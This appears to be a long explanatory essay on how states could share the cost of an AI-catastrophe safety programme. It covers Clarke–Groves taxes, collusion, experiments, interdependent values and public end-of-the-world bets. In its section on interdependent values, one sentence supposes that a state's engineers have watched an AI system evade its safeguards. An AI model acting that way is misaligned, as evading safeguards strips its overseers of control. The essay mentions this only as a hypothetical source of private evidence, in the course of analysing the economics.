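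Any report of 7% or more from A leaves the programme in place and A's tax at $150bn, so the cut from 10% to 7% that saved A $50bn under proportional sharing now saves it nothing. If A reports less than 7%, the programme stops and A loses its $150bn gain. A would also lose by exaggerating. If it pushed the $900bn programme through by reporting 13%, it would gain $200bn but pay a tax of $350bn, which is what B and C would lose.

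The tax is due as soon as the states have reported, and it doesn't require a panel of honest forecasters. But the proof assumes that the programme's value to each state doesn't depend on what the other states know, so it fails if A's report would change what B and C think the programme is worth to them.

### A losing state and a surplus that nobody can keep

C pays $200bn for protection that it values at $50bn, so it is $150bn worse off than with no programme, and the participation constraint fails. If C left, A and B would have to pay $300bn each. The programme would still pass, because A's gain of $200bn before tax would exceed B's loss of $100bn. But B would then want to leave too, and A would not pay $600bn alone.

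Different shares could solve the problem. All three states would gain if their shares were fixed at $400bn, $160bn and $40bn, the amounts they owed under honest proportional sharing. Any two would then approve the programme without the third, so no state would be pivotal or owe tax. The same is true of any fixed division from which all three gain. To choose one, however, the group must know roughly what each state believes before any of them reports, and adjusting the shares afterwards would give the states a new reason to lie.

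The other cost is the $150bn that A pays in tax. The equal shares already cover the programme, so this money is a surplus, and in this case it equals the programme's entire net benefit. If it leaves the group, the three states together are no better off than before. If A believed 9% instead of 10%, the programme's net benefit would be $100bn but A's tax would still be $150bn, so the group would be $50bn worse off despite making the right decision.

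Returning the money in equal parts of $50bn as a remedy would give B and C a reason to underreport. If B reported 1% instead of 4%, the programme would still just pass, A's tax would rise to $300bn, and B's refund would double to $100bn. C could raise its refund to about $67bn by reporting zero. If B and C both did this, the reported net values would add up to −$50bn and the programme would fail.

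A refund does not distort a state's incentives if it depends only on what the other states report. But the group must then be able to afford the refund whatever that state reports. The group would have collected no tax if A had reported 4%, if B had reported 7%, or if C had reported 4%, in each case with the other reports unchanged. So a group that cannot risk a deficit cannot promise any of them a refund.

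### Why no cleverer rule escapes both costs

Any rule that keeps honesty dominant, always picks the best decision and also balances the budget would have to come from a narrow class. Laffont and Green (1977) showed in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that every mechanism with the first two properties belongs to the class that Groves proposed. In that class, an honest state's payoff is the group's net benefit, *W*, plus an amount that depends only on the other states' reports.

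The budget therefore cannot always balance. If *H* is the sum of the three extra amounts, the states' payoffs add up to 3*W* + *H*. With a balanced budget they must add up to *W*, so *H* has to equal −2*W* for every combination of beliefs, including the eight in which each state believes either 10% or 1%.

| States that believe 10% | Number of combinations | *W* in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | $900bn |
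| Two | 3 | $450bn |
| One | 3 | $0 |
| None | 1 | $0 |

A's extra amount doesn't depend on A's own report, so it stays the same when A switches from 10% to 1% and the others keep their reports. Each such switch changes whether the number of worried states is odd or even. A's extra amounts therefore have the same total over the four odd combinations as over the four even ones, and so do B's and C's. This means *H* must have equal totals too. If *H* were always −2*W*, *W* would also have equal totals, but it adds up to $900bn over the odd combinations and $1,350bn over the even ones, so *H* cannot be −2*W* for every combination.

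*Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, reports that Green and Laffont proved one case of this impossibility in 1976, and mentions an exception for participants with a particular quadratic type of preference. Walker's *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (1980) proved more generally that under any mechanism nobody can manipulate, the outcome falls short of the optimum for virtually every combination of preferences. Green and Laffont found that the expected imbalance can become negligible as the number of participants grows, but a group of three states, or even a dozen, gets little of that benefit.

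Respecting every state's right to refuse turns the surplus into a deficit. Suppose each state pays the lowest value it could have reported without stopping the programme, given the other two reports. A pays $350bn, B pays $50bn and C pays nothing. Honest reporting is still each state's dominant strategy and all three gain, but the payments cover only $400bn of the $600bn cost.

No rule can collect more than that if it makes honesty a dominant strategy, makes the efficient decision and never charges a state more than the programme is worth to it. A could claim to believe 7% and still get the programme, and a state that believed 7% would refuse to pay more than $350bn. C could claim to believe zero and pay nothing. An outsider would therefore have to supply the missing $200bn, but there are few outsiders because a worldwide catastrophe would affect nearly every state.

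Consent becomes a greater obstacle as the number of participants grows. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where each participant's value is private and independent of the others'. They showed that the probability of approving a worthwhile project falls to zero as more participants are added. The theorem covers weaker forms of incentive compatibility than dominant strategies, so relaxing the demand for honesty does not avoid the problem.

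The reason is that each state's report is less likely to change the decision in a bigger group. Suppose there are a hundred states, each equally likely to put the risk at 10% or 1%, and a programme that costs $200bn per state. The programme is worth $275bn to the average state, so it should almost certainly go ahead. A state that believes 1% will pay at most $50bn. A state that believes 10% can claim to believe 1% and will hardly ever change the decision by doing so, so the group can't charge it much more than $50bn either. The payments therefore cover roughly a quarter of the cost.

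Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) studied mechanisms in which participation is voluntary, honesty is a dominant strategy and the budget never runs a deficit. Among those that no other such mechanism improves on, only unanimity treats all participants alike. Under equal shares, C would veto the programme and A would lose a net benefit of $300bn. States would vote honestly, but their votes would reveal only whether each accepts its share.

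### Paying for the expected effect on others

In the same 1979 article, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by dropping the requirement that honest reporting be a dominant strategy. Under their rule, a state's payment depends on how its report would affect the others on average, given what everyone expects the others to believe. Pratt and Zeckhauser call these expected-externality payments in *Incentive-based Decentralization*.

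Suppose everyone knows that each state is equally likely to believe 10%, 4% or 1%, independently of the others. Before anyone reports, the designer can then calculate how each possible report from one state would affect the other two on average.

| Report | Chance that the programme goes ahead | Expected net value to the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | $100bn |
| 4% | 67% | $167bn |
| 1% | 56% | $167bn |

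A report of 10% gives a lower figure because it makes the programme go ahead even when the other two states would lose by it. Each state receives the amount next to its report, and the other two each pay half of it, so the budget balances exactly. A receives $100bn and pays $167bn, while B and C each receive $167bn and pay $133bn. A ends up $233bn better off instead of $150bn.

Honesty remains A's best choice on average. Leaving aside what A owes the others, which its report cannot change, A expects $400bn if it reports honestly. Of this, $300bn comes from the programme, which is then certain to go ahead, and $100bn comes from payments. If A reported 4%, it would receive $167bn in payments, but the programme would have only a 67% chance of going ahead, so A's expected total would fall to $367bn.

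That calculation depends on A sharing the designer's expectations. Claiming 4% raises A's payment by $67bn, so A benefits if it thinks the claim has less than a 22% chance of stopping the programme. Under the designer's assumptions, that chance is 33%. An intelligence report suggesting that B and C were more worried than people thought could lead A to lie. Under the Clarke–Groves tax, A could ignore such a report.

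The payments also require independence, meaning that a state can infer nothing about the others' beliefs from its own. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition very restrictive, since it implies that what each participant expects of the others is common knowledge. They proved that a weaker condition is enough when the number of possible beliefs is finite, and *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, later gave a condition more general than any in the earlier literature. Under either condition, the designer would still have to find out what the governments expect of one another, and they would have reason to misstate that too.

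And C still loses. It pays $200bn, gets $50bn of protection and $33bn in payments, and is $117bn worse off than with no programme.

### How two states can escape the tax together

Because honesty is a dominant strategy, no party can gain by lying alone, but two parties can gain by colluding. If B reports 7% instead of 4%, B and C together appear to break even on the $600bn programme, so it would go ahead without A, and A owes no tax. B's lie saves A $150bn and costs B nothing, because B's own bill stays at $200bn, so A would be willing to pay B to lie. The programme was worth funding anyway, so this collusion does no damage, and it keeps the tax money inside the group.

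The same trick can do harm by getting the $900bn programme approved when the group should reject it. A gains $200bn from the programme, B loses $100bn and C loses $250bn. If A and B both report 11%, each claims a net value of $250bn, which on its own exactly cancels C's loss. Leaving out either report would not reverse the decision, so neither A nor B is pivotal and neither pays tax. A can then pay B $150bn on the side, which leaves each of them $50bn better off and C $250bn worse off.

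A would have to make the side payment conditional on the programme going ahead, since B could otherwise take the money and report honestly. Two allies could easily honour such a contract. It would also be hard to detect, because the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 12%.

B can use its report against A as well. By reporting 1% on the $600bn programme, B doubles A's tax to $300bn and wipes out A's gain, again at no cost to itself. The dominant-strategy proof shows only that B cannot gain by lying, which gives B little reason to be honest if it wants A to be poorer.

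### Laboratory tests of the tax

*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reviews the many experiments on whether people behave as such proofs predict in auctions, voting systems and other mechanisms. Early results for the Clarke–Groves tax, which experimenters often call the pivotal mechanism, were poor. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the rule to groups of five or ten people who knew their own values but not each other's. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful. The experimenters could not explain this failure, which cost the groups more than they had expected.

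Mori and Kawagoe (2001) offered an explanation. In any particular situation, other reports always do as well as the truth, as A's reports of 7%, 10% and 25% all do. Participants must understand the whole structure of payoffs to see that honesty is the only report that is never worse than another. In the experiment, some participants heard only the rule, some also played with a variety of values, and some received detailed tables of what every combination of reports would pay. With the tables, truthful bids rose from 16% to 47%.

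Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, gave participants the tables but not the rule. Forty students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology played 20 rounds in changing pairs. One member of each pair valued a project at 9 and the other at 13, and both knew both values. The project cost 20, so it was worth doing.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Choices of a dominant strategy |
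|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | The rule | under 10% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | The rule | 16% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | The rule and payoff tables | 47% |
| Homma and colleagues, lower-value member | Payoff tables only | 74% |
| Homma and colleagues, higher-value member | Payoff tables only | 82% |

The experiments also differ in group size and in what people knew about each other, so the tables may not explain all of the improvement. Homma and colleagues counted two neighbouring numbers as dominant for each player, because both always gave that player the same payoff.

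Another 40 students used a simpler rule in the same situation. Each offered a contribution, and the project went ahead if the offers covered the cost; otherwise they kept their money. The project went ahead in 316 of 400 cases, compared with at least 370 of 400 under the tax. However, the published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports no significant difference in how often the two rules led to the right decision.

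Participants kept more of the gain under the contribution rule. Under the tax, the member who valued the project at 9 paid 10, an equal share of the cost, and so was worse off, as C is, while the other member paid a tax that benefited nobody. The contribution rule had an advantage here because people who know each other's values can work out how to split the cost, whereas states that conceal their beliefs cannot. The rule has also done worse elsewhere. In an experiment by Marks and Croson, cited by Homma and colleagues, it led to the right decision only about half the time.

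The tax has another weakness that better presentation cannot fix. If A, B and C all report zero, none of them gains by changing its report alone. To get the programme approved, A would have to outweigh an apparent loss of $400bn to the other two, and would then owe $400bn in tax for a programme worth a net $300bn to it. All three could therefore keep reporting zero, even though honesty is a dominant strategy for each. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) compared the pivotal mechanism, which has many equilibria of this kind, with a Groves mechanism that has only one equilibrium. Participants chose dominant strategies significantly more often under the Groves mechanism.

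A group deciding on a single indivisible programme cannot make that switch. *Secure implementation* (2007) proves that no rule of this more robust kind always picks the option with the greatest total benefit for a yes-or-no project. Such rules do exist in many settings where the level of spending can vary. Healy's comparison of five public-good rules also let the level vary, and the Clarke–Groves rule was the most efficient.

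Varying the level of spending makes small lies costly, because every report changes the total a little. It also makes every state pivotal. In the scalable version of the example, honest reports lead to $476bn of spending. Each state would pay a third of that, plus a tax for moving the total away from what the other two would have chosen. The taxes are about $106bn for A, $3bn for B and $37bn for C. C is taxed for holding spending down, and it loses $153bn overall, slightly more than under the all-or-nothing programme.

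### Bohm's Swedish field study

Governments have rarely tried anything like this. Saijo recalls the economist Johansen's 1977 objection that people had almost never obtained a public good by revealing their preferences for it. Peter Bohm's work in Sweden is the best-known exception. In *Estimating the demand for public goods*, Bohm (1972) tested five ways of asking people what a public good was worth to them when they made a real collective choice and owed real payments. He concluded that economists may have exaggerated the risk of misrepresentation.

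He later took the question to local governments, which had to state how much they would pay for a census. *A Mechanism for Allocating the Expenses of Public Goods* analyses the rule he used to share the cost. The rule gave participants reasons to misstate their demand, but the project still went ahead.

This is encouraging because the respondents were public bodies with budgets rather than students. But the project's success does not prove that they were honest, since a participant can often shade its report without stopping the project. The stakes were also far smaller than $200bn, and an official who would not bother to shade a bid for a census might do so when the sum could decide an election.

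The analysis of the Swedish rule proposes two changes. The first decides at random whether a participant would gain by overstating or by understating, which weakens the incentive to do either. The second makes telling the truth a weakly dominant strategy, as the Clarke–Groves tax does.

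## When one state's warning is evidence for the others

The proof for the Clarke–Groves tax assumes that the programme's value to each state does not depend on what other states know. This is reasonable for tastes. If A enjoys parks more than B does, learning this gives B no reason to enjoy them more. But A's estimate of a danger may rest on something B does not know. If A puts the risk at 10% because its engineers have watched an AI system evade its safeguards, B and C would raise their own estimates if they learned of it. Values are interdependent when one participant's private information would change what the good is worth to the others. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an auction of drilling rights, where one bidder's knowledge of whether there is oil matters to every bidder.

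### How the incentive to shade becomes an incentive to exaggerate

Suppose only A has evidence that the others lack, and B and C would each move halfway to A's estimate if they trusted it. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of weighted average as the simplest and most often assumed model of interdependence. The designer therefore calculates the $600bn programme's value to B from the average of B's and A's reported probabilities, and does the same for C. The shares stay at $200bn each.

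Under the Clarke–Groves rule, A's payment depends on how its report affects B and C. When values are private, A may have to pay but never receives money, because its report can only move the group away from the decision B and C would have made without it. Here, A's warning is also evidence for B and C, so its report raises the designer's estimate of what they gain from the programme. B and C would reject the programme without A's report, so A receives their whole estimated net gain.

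| A reports | Probability used for B | Probability used for C | Estimated net gain to B and C, paid to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 5.5% | $225bn |
| 20% | 12% | 10.5% | $725bn |
| 50% | 27% | 25.5% | $2,225bn |

Each extra percentage point A reports adds half a point to B's figure and half a point to C's. Each half-point is worth $25bn, so A's transfer rises by $50bn. A state that believed the risk was 1% would have the same reason to report 50%, so B and C would learn nothing from the report. Somebody outside the group would also have to fund the transfer, since the three shares only just cover the programme.

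This can be fixed if A's information is a single number. The designer works out the lowest report from A that would still get the programme approved, and charges A as if it had reported that. If B and C report honestly, this threshold is 4.75%. At that report B and C together appear to lose $37.5bn, so A pays $37.5bn in tax, whether it reports 5% or 50%. Together with its share, A pays $237.5bn, which is what the programme is worth to a state that believes 4.75%. A therefore wants the programme approved only when its true belief is above the threshold.

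Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) prove in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that a charge of this kind works for one-dimensional information under a fairly mild condition. If a state's evidence makes one option more attractive to that state relative to another, it must also make that option relatively more attractive to the group as a whole. The example meets this condition. The condition would fail if news that AI was becoming very powerful made A keener on joint restraint but made B and C much keener to race. The group would then want restraint only when A's evidence was weak, while A would want it only when the evidence was strong.

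Even where the remedy works, it gives a weaker guarantee than the original tax. Suppose A believes 1% but reports 5%, and B honestly reports 4%. B's report gets the programme approved, and B pays $200bn for protection that is really worth $125bn to it. B would have done better to report less than 3%. As *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) points out, honesty cannot be a dominant strategy when one participant's lie can lead the designer to overcharge another. A designer can achieve at most an ex post equilibrium, in which honesty is each participant's best choice whatever evidence the others hold, provided the others report it honestly.

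### Why two pieces of information are harder than one

A's interest in a programme depends on its evidence about the danger, which matters to everyone, and on advantages that matter only to A, such as contracts for its own industry. For the $900bn programme, with shares of $300bn, A's evidence might point to a 10% risk and A might have no other interest. Alternatively, the evidence might point to a 4% risk, but the programme would bring A's industry $300bn.

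| A's evidence | A's other interest | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | $500bn | $350bn | $275bn | $1,125bn |
| 4% | $300bn | $500bn | $200bn | $125bn | $825bn |

The group should build the programme in the first case and not in the second. But A stands to gain $200bn before any tax in both, so any report that suits it in one case suits it equally well in the other, and no schedule of payments can separate the two. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit an early version of this argument to the economist Eric Maskin, and show that full efficiency is impossible even if A's evidence has only a very small effect on the others. In that case no mechanism can get every decision right, but the loss need not be large.

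Their main theorem covers information that bears on several options. It requires what they call congruence, meaning that a participant must trade off its information about one option against its information about another at the same rate as the group does. Suppose the states are choosing between safety programmes X and Y. Each favourable point in A's evidence about X is worth $50bn to A and $50bn to the other two states together. Each favourable point about Y is worth $50bn to A but $150bn to the others. Congruence fails here because A weighs the two kinds of evidence equally, while the group gives a point about Y twice the weight of a point about X.

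A prefers X by $100bn whether it has six points for X and four for Y, or eight for X and six for Y. For the group, however, A's evidence favours Y by $200bn in the first case and $400bn in the second. If the other states' evidence favours X by $300bn, the group should choose X in the first case and Y in the second, but A's own interests are the same in both.

Congruence holds automatically if A's information matters only to A (the private-value case) or matters equally to everybody. Otherwise the weights must satisfy an exact equation, and the slightest change in one of them would break it. The weights that satisfy it form a set of measure zero. The one-dimensional condition is an inequality, so it still holds after small changes.

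The theorem requires only that honesty be an equilibrium on average. It does not require that the budget balance or that anyone would agree to take part. According to the paper, the theorem's most restrictive assumption is that participants' information is independent. States studying the same danger will often have related evidence, and some of the repairs make use of that relationship.

Settling for an approximately good decision does not solve the problem for a public good either. Cohen and colleagues studied cases in which even the one-dimensional condition fails. If the designer can exclude people from the good, as with a library, a mechanism can guarantee at least a quarter of the greatest possible total benefit. It picks some participants at random, uses their information and excludes them from the benefits, so they have no stake in what they report. If exclusion is impossible, as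 with protection against a worldwide catastrophe, in some cases no mechanism that keeps participants honest can guarantee more than choosing a project at random would.

### Evidence or different priors?

These results apply only if the states disagree because they have seen different evidence. A and C might instead have read the same research and reached different conclusions because their priors differ. C would then learn nothing from hearing that A believes 10%, so values would be private and the Clarke–Groves proof would hold. By contrast, Bayesian methods that score states against one another can use related private evidence but generally fail when priors differ.

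A designer can do harm by mistaking a difference in priors for a difference in evidence, or the reverse. If the states differ only in their priors, averaging A's report into B's and C's values gives A a reason to exaggerate without improving any decision. If A has real evidence and the designer ignores it, B and C report values that are too low, and the group may reject a programme that all three would have wanted.

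An experiment on AI risk suggests that priors matter a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither camp changed its view much after seeing new information and the other side's arguments. They still disagreed about AI's long-term future and about which side bore the burden of proof.

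That is what one would expect if the two camps had different priors and little private evidence. But the participants could share the material they were arguing about, whereas a government with intelligence reports or a company with unpublished test results may know something that would change a sceptic's mind. A state's 10% probably mixes evidence with its prior, and other states can't tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

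### Waiting to see what the decision was worth

In 2004 the economist Claudio Mezzetti avoided the impossibility result by splitting the mechanism into two stages. Participants first report their information, and the group decides. They then experience the outcome and report what it was worth to them, and the designer sets the transfers only after these second reports. A's transfer depends on the benefit B and C actually receive, so A cannot increase that transfer by exaggerating the danger.

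*Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2019) illustrates the advantage with a sale adapted from a textbook by Roger Myerson. The seller knows whether a good is of high or low quality. A high-quality good is worth 40 to the seller and 50 to the buyer, and a low-quality good is worth 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer. They should always trade, but under an ordinary mechanism the price cannot depend on the seller's description, since any seller would give the description that fetched more. A seller with a high-quality good will not accept less than 40. The buyer thinks there is only a 20% chance of high quality, so the buyer will not pay more than 34, and voluntary trade cannot always take place.

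In the two-stage version, the buyer takes the good, learns its value and reports it. The seller receives the reported value less a fixed amount, say 5, or 45 for a high-quality good and 25 for a low-quality one. The buyer pays the value implied by the seller's description, also less 5. Both gain from trading, the payments balance if both are honest, and the seller gains nothing by overstating the quality.

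Mezzetti's scheme uses only the losses that states actually suffer, so nobody has to establish whether the programme prevented a catastrophe. For AI risk, that is a clear advantage over scoring a forecast of what would have happened without the programme. But if a catastrophe occurred, A would owe $20 trillion for the other states' losses, whether or not the group had built the programme. A believes a 5% risk would remain with the programme in place, so it would want about $1 trillion in advance to accept that liability. As with scoring rules, A's payment would fall due only after the catastrophe, when it might be impossible to collect. If no catastrophe occurred, the accounts would stay open until the danger had passed.

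### Getting honest reports of what happened

Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call Mezzetti's mechanism elegant but identify a major weakness. A participant's second report does not affect its own payment, so the participant has no incentive either to lie or to be honest, and the theory assumes it will be honest. If B overstated its benefit by $100bn, for example, A would receive $100bn more at no cost to B, so a small bribe would be enough to persuade B to lie.

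Their modified mechanism uses a penalty to make honesty in the second stage strictly better than lying. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) explains how this kind of penalty works. The designer uses everyone's first reports to calculate what each participant's payoff should be, then charges the participant the square of the difference between that figure and the payoff it later reports. If everyone's first report was honest, the true payoff matches the calculation, so reporting it carries no penalty.

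The penalty can backfire if the first reports are public. Suppose A believes the risk is 10% but reports 20%. The calculated value of the programme to B is then $600bn, although the true value is $350bn. If B can see A's report, it can avoid the penalty by claiming $600bn, which makes A's false report look true. Nath and colleagues therefore have the designer keep the first reports secret. Governments would find this hard to accept, because A's warning is the reason B and C are being asked to pay for the programme.

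A rare catastrophe poses a more basic difficulty, because the penalty assumes that the evidence determines the payoff. With a 7% risk, B loses either $10 trillion or nothing, and neither matches the expected loss of $700 billion. B would always be penalized for honestly reporting what happened, so it would do better to repeat the forecast.

Voluntary participation is another obstacle. Kunimoto and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms*, found that a budget-balanced version of Mezzetti's scheme produces efficient voluntary trade when only one side has private information. When both sides had private information, it never worked in their example. What they call the "shoot-the-liar" mechanism, which fines a trader if the payoff the other trader observes contradicts the first reports, sometimes succeeded.

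*Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2026) relaxes the goal to approximately efficient trade and identifies a condition under which a version of shoot-the-liar achieves it. The 2019 account of the exact version shows why a condition of this kind is needed. Every buyer except the most eager must face some chance that the buyer and seller should not trade. When they don't trade, the seller keeps the good, discovers its value and can expose a buyer who understated it. If trade were certain, a buyer could understate the value, pay less and never be caught.

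Observers can prove that a state lied about its risk estimate only if they see something that the reported estimate rules out. A reported risk of 1% and one of 10% are both compatible with a catastrophe and with ten years without one. A fine that applied only to provable lies would therefore never be imposed unless a state had claimed certainty.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation* (Liu, Lu and Shi, 2026) studies trades in which the buyer learns its information before the seller does. This timing makes efficient trade possible with a balanced budget when values are private, but it may not be enough when values are interdependent, depending on how the seller's cost responds to what the buyer knows.

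### Collecting the shared evidence first

In *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, McLean and Postlewaite (2015) reverse the order. Participants first report only their evidence about the state of the world. The designer combines these reports into a probability and publishes it. Everyone then has the same estimate of the danger, so the programme's value to each state depends only on that state's own stakes. Because values are now private, the group can use the Clarke–Groves tax. In *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) apply a two-stage mechanism to matching buyers with sellers.

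Participants still need a reason to report their evidence honestly. McLean and Postlewaite's simplest example has three bidders and two equally likely states of the world. Each bidder receives a signal that is probably correct, and earns a reward if its report agrees with the majority. As in reciprocal scoring, a bidder's own signal is its best guide to what the others will report.

The reward can be small if each participant is "informationally small", meaning that its report is unlikely to change the combined probability much. Suppose A, B and C each receive a signal that the world is dangerous or safe, and that lying gains a state $50bn when the other two disagree and nothing otherwise. If the signals are 80% accurate, the other two disagree 32% of the time, so a lie gains $16bn on average. Reporting honestly raises a state's chance of being in the majority from 48% to 84%, so the reward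 for being in the majority must be at least $44bn. If the signals are 99% accurate, about $1bn is enough.

This scheme suits a catastrophe better than Mezzetti's, because the designer can pay the reward at once. It works best when several states have good evidence about the same thing. But like the truth serum, it does not reward a discovery that only A has made, because an honest A would be in the minority. McLean and Postlewaite's theorem requires each participant's expectations about the others' signals to change with its own signal, but A may learn nothing from its discovery about what B and C have seen.

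Different priors can also lead a state to conceal an alarming signal. A state that initially gave the dangerous world a 1% chance would raise this to only about 4% after an alarming signal that was 80% accurate. It would still see about a 78% chance that any given other state had received a reassuring signal, so the majority reward would lead it to conceal the alarm. The general version of the mechanism uses a scoring rule that can correct for this, but the designer must know what signals each state expects the others to have received. McLean and Postlewaite call the usual assumption that everyone knows such things "heroic". When there are only two possible states of the world, they can assume only that the range of the signals' accuracy is known.

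### When states can show their evidence

A government that can prove what it knows does not need a reward for reporting it honestly. If B and C can repeat the tests behind A's warning, A can withhold its results but cannot exaggerate them.

Whether A can gain by withholding its test results depends on how the others interpret silence. Suppose everyone knows that A has run a test, that the result points to a risk of 10%, 4% or 1% with equal probability, and that A's bill will rise with the risk. If B and C responded to silence by assuming the average of 5%, A would publish a result of 4% or 1%. B and C could then infer that silence meant 10%, so A would gain nothing by withholding that result. If A instead benefited from alarm, B and C could take silence to mean 1%.

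This reasoning fails if the others do not know whether A has any evidence, since silence may mean that it ran no test. It also fails if they cannot tell whether A wants to look alarmed or calm. And A could run twenty tests and show only the one it liked. The group can deal with some of these problems by agreeing on the tests and a date for the results before any testing begins. Disclosure still has drawbacks when the evidence would reveal a state's capabilities or help others build something dangerous.

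Where disclosure is possible, it can do more than the refined payment rules. If B and C saw A's evidence and revised their estimates to 7% and 5.5%, the $600bn programme would be worth $350bn to B and $275bn to C. If each state paid an equal share of $200bn, A would gain $300bn, B $150bn and C $75bn. All three would join willingly, and none would be pivotal, so nobody would owe tax. A would also be $150bn better off than if it kept its evidence private under the Clarke–Groves tax, so it would have good reason to disclose. A company would not have the same reason to disclose test results that would delay its own product.

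Evidence cannot completely replace a reported probability. C might accept every test result and still put the risk lower than A does, because its prior is different. But the remaining disagreement would then not come from private information, so the group could go back to asking for probabilities under the Clarke–Groves tax.

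## Public bets on AI catastrophe

A group that doubts a state's reported probability could ask the state to bet on it. An ordinary bet on human extinction is useless, since nobody who won it could collect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) describes an alternative in which the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime and repays it, with a premium, only if the world survives.

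### The terms of three bets

In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030 (GMT). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Nobody may argue that the world is a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone. Yudkowsky's debt passes to his main heir if that heir inherits more than $200 from him.

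Vasco Grilo, who wanted to give more to animal charities, made a larger bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, an investor. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom.

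Colbourn made a second bet in 2026, this time with Caplan. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal than his own first bet because he will double his money in under four years. He says pessimists should prefer it too, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

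### The break-even belief

Let *p* be the pessimist's probability that the world ends before the repayment date, and *m* the number of dollars he repays for each dollar he receives. The bet then costs him (1 − *p*)*m* on average. Suppose that raising the dollar some other way would cost him *R* dollars over the same term, whether or not the world ends. The bet is cheaper only if (1 − *p*)*m* is less than *R*, which means

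*p* > 1 − *R*/*m*.

All three bets have an *m* of 2, but their lengths differ, and so does *R*. The table gives the break-even belief for an alternative that costs 5% or 10% a year above inflation. The 2026 figures are ranges because the bet's length depends on when in the year it began.

| Bet | Term | Annual interest if the world survives | Break-even belief, alternative at 5% | Break-even belief, alternative at 10% |
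|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% | none needed |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 years | 21% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3 to 4 years | 19–26% | 39–42% | 27–33% |

Colbourn's first bet was consistent with what he said he believed. His median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he put the chance of extinction before the deadline at just under 50%, above the 40% threshold. Yudkowsky's bet is much weaker evidence of his beliefs. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 5% needed to put the chance of catastrophe at only 6% to take it, and someone who would otherwise borrow at 10% should have taken it even if they put that chance at zero.

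Yudkowsky gave another reason for the bet in a comment under Caplan's announcement. He said that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so he proposed the bet, half in jest, to put Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability.

Another commenter reported a more narrowly focused bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. The bet therefore depends mainly on whether people could survive such an AI, and much less on how soon one arrives, but it can stay open for decades.

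### Cheaper credit and the disappearing belief

The break-even formula assumes that the pessimist bears the cost *R* even if the world ends. This is roughly true if he repays the loan in monthly instalments, most of which fall due before then, but false if he repays it in one sum at the end of the term. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to pay back a mortgage after the end of the world either. If the alternative is a loan repaid in one sum, it costs (1 − *p*)*R* on average instead of *R*. The factor (1 − *p*) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the pessimist should take whichever loan has the lower rate, whatever he believes.

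The optimist's belief cancels out in the same way. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. He would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it ended.

Several people told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply. He replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was small and irregular, although he owned a house and other investments. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he could lose his collateral if prices fell. Grilo argued that a pessimist should borrow from banks until their terms are as bad as the bet's, and then do both. On that view, a person's total borrowing is better evidence of their beliefs than any one bet. Caplan remarks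 that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years.

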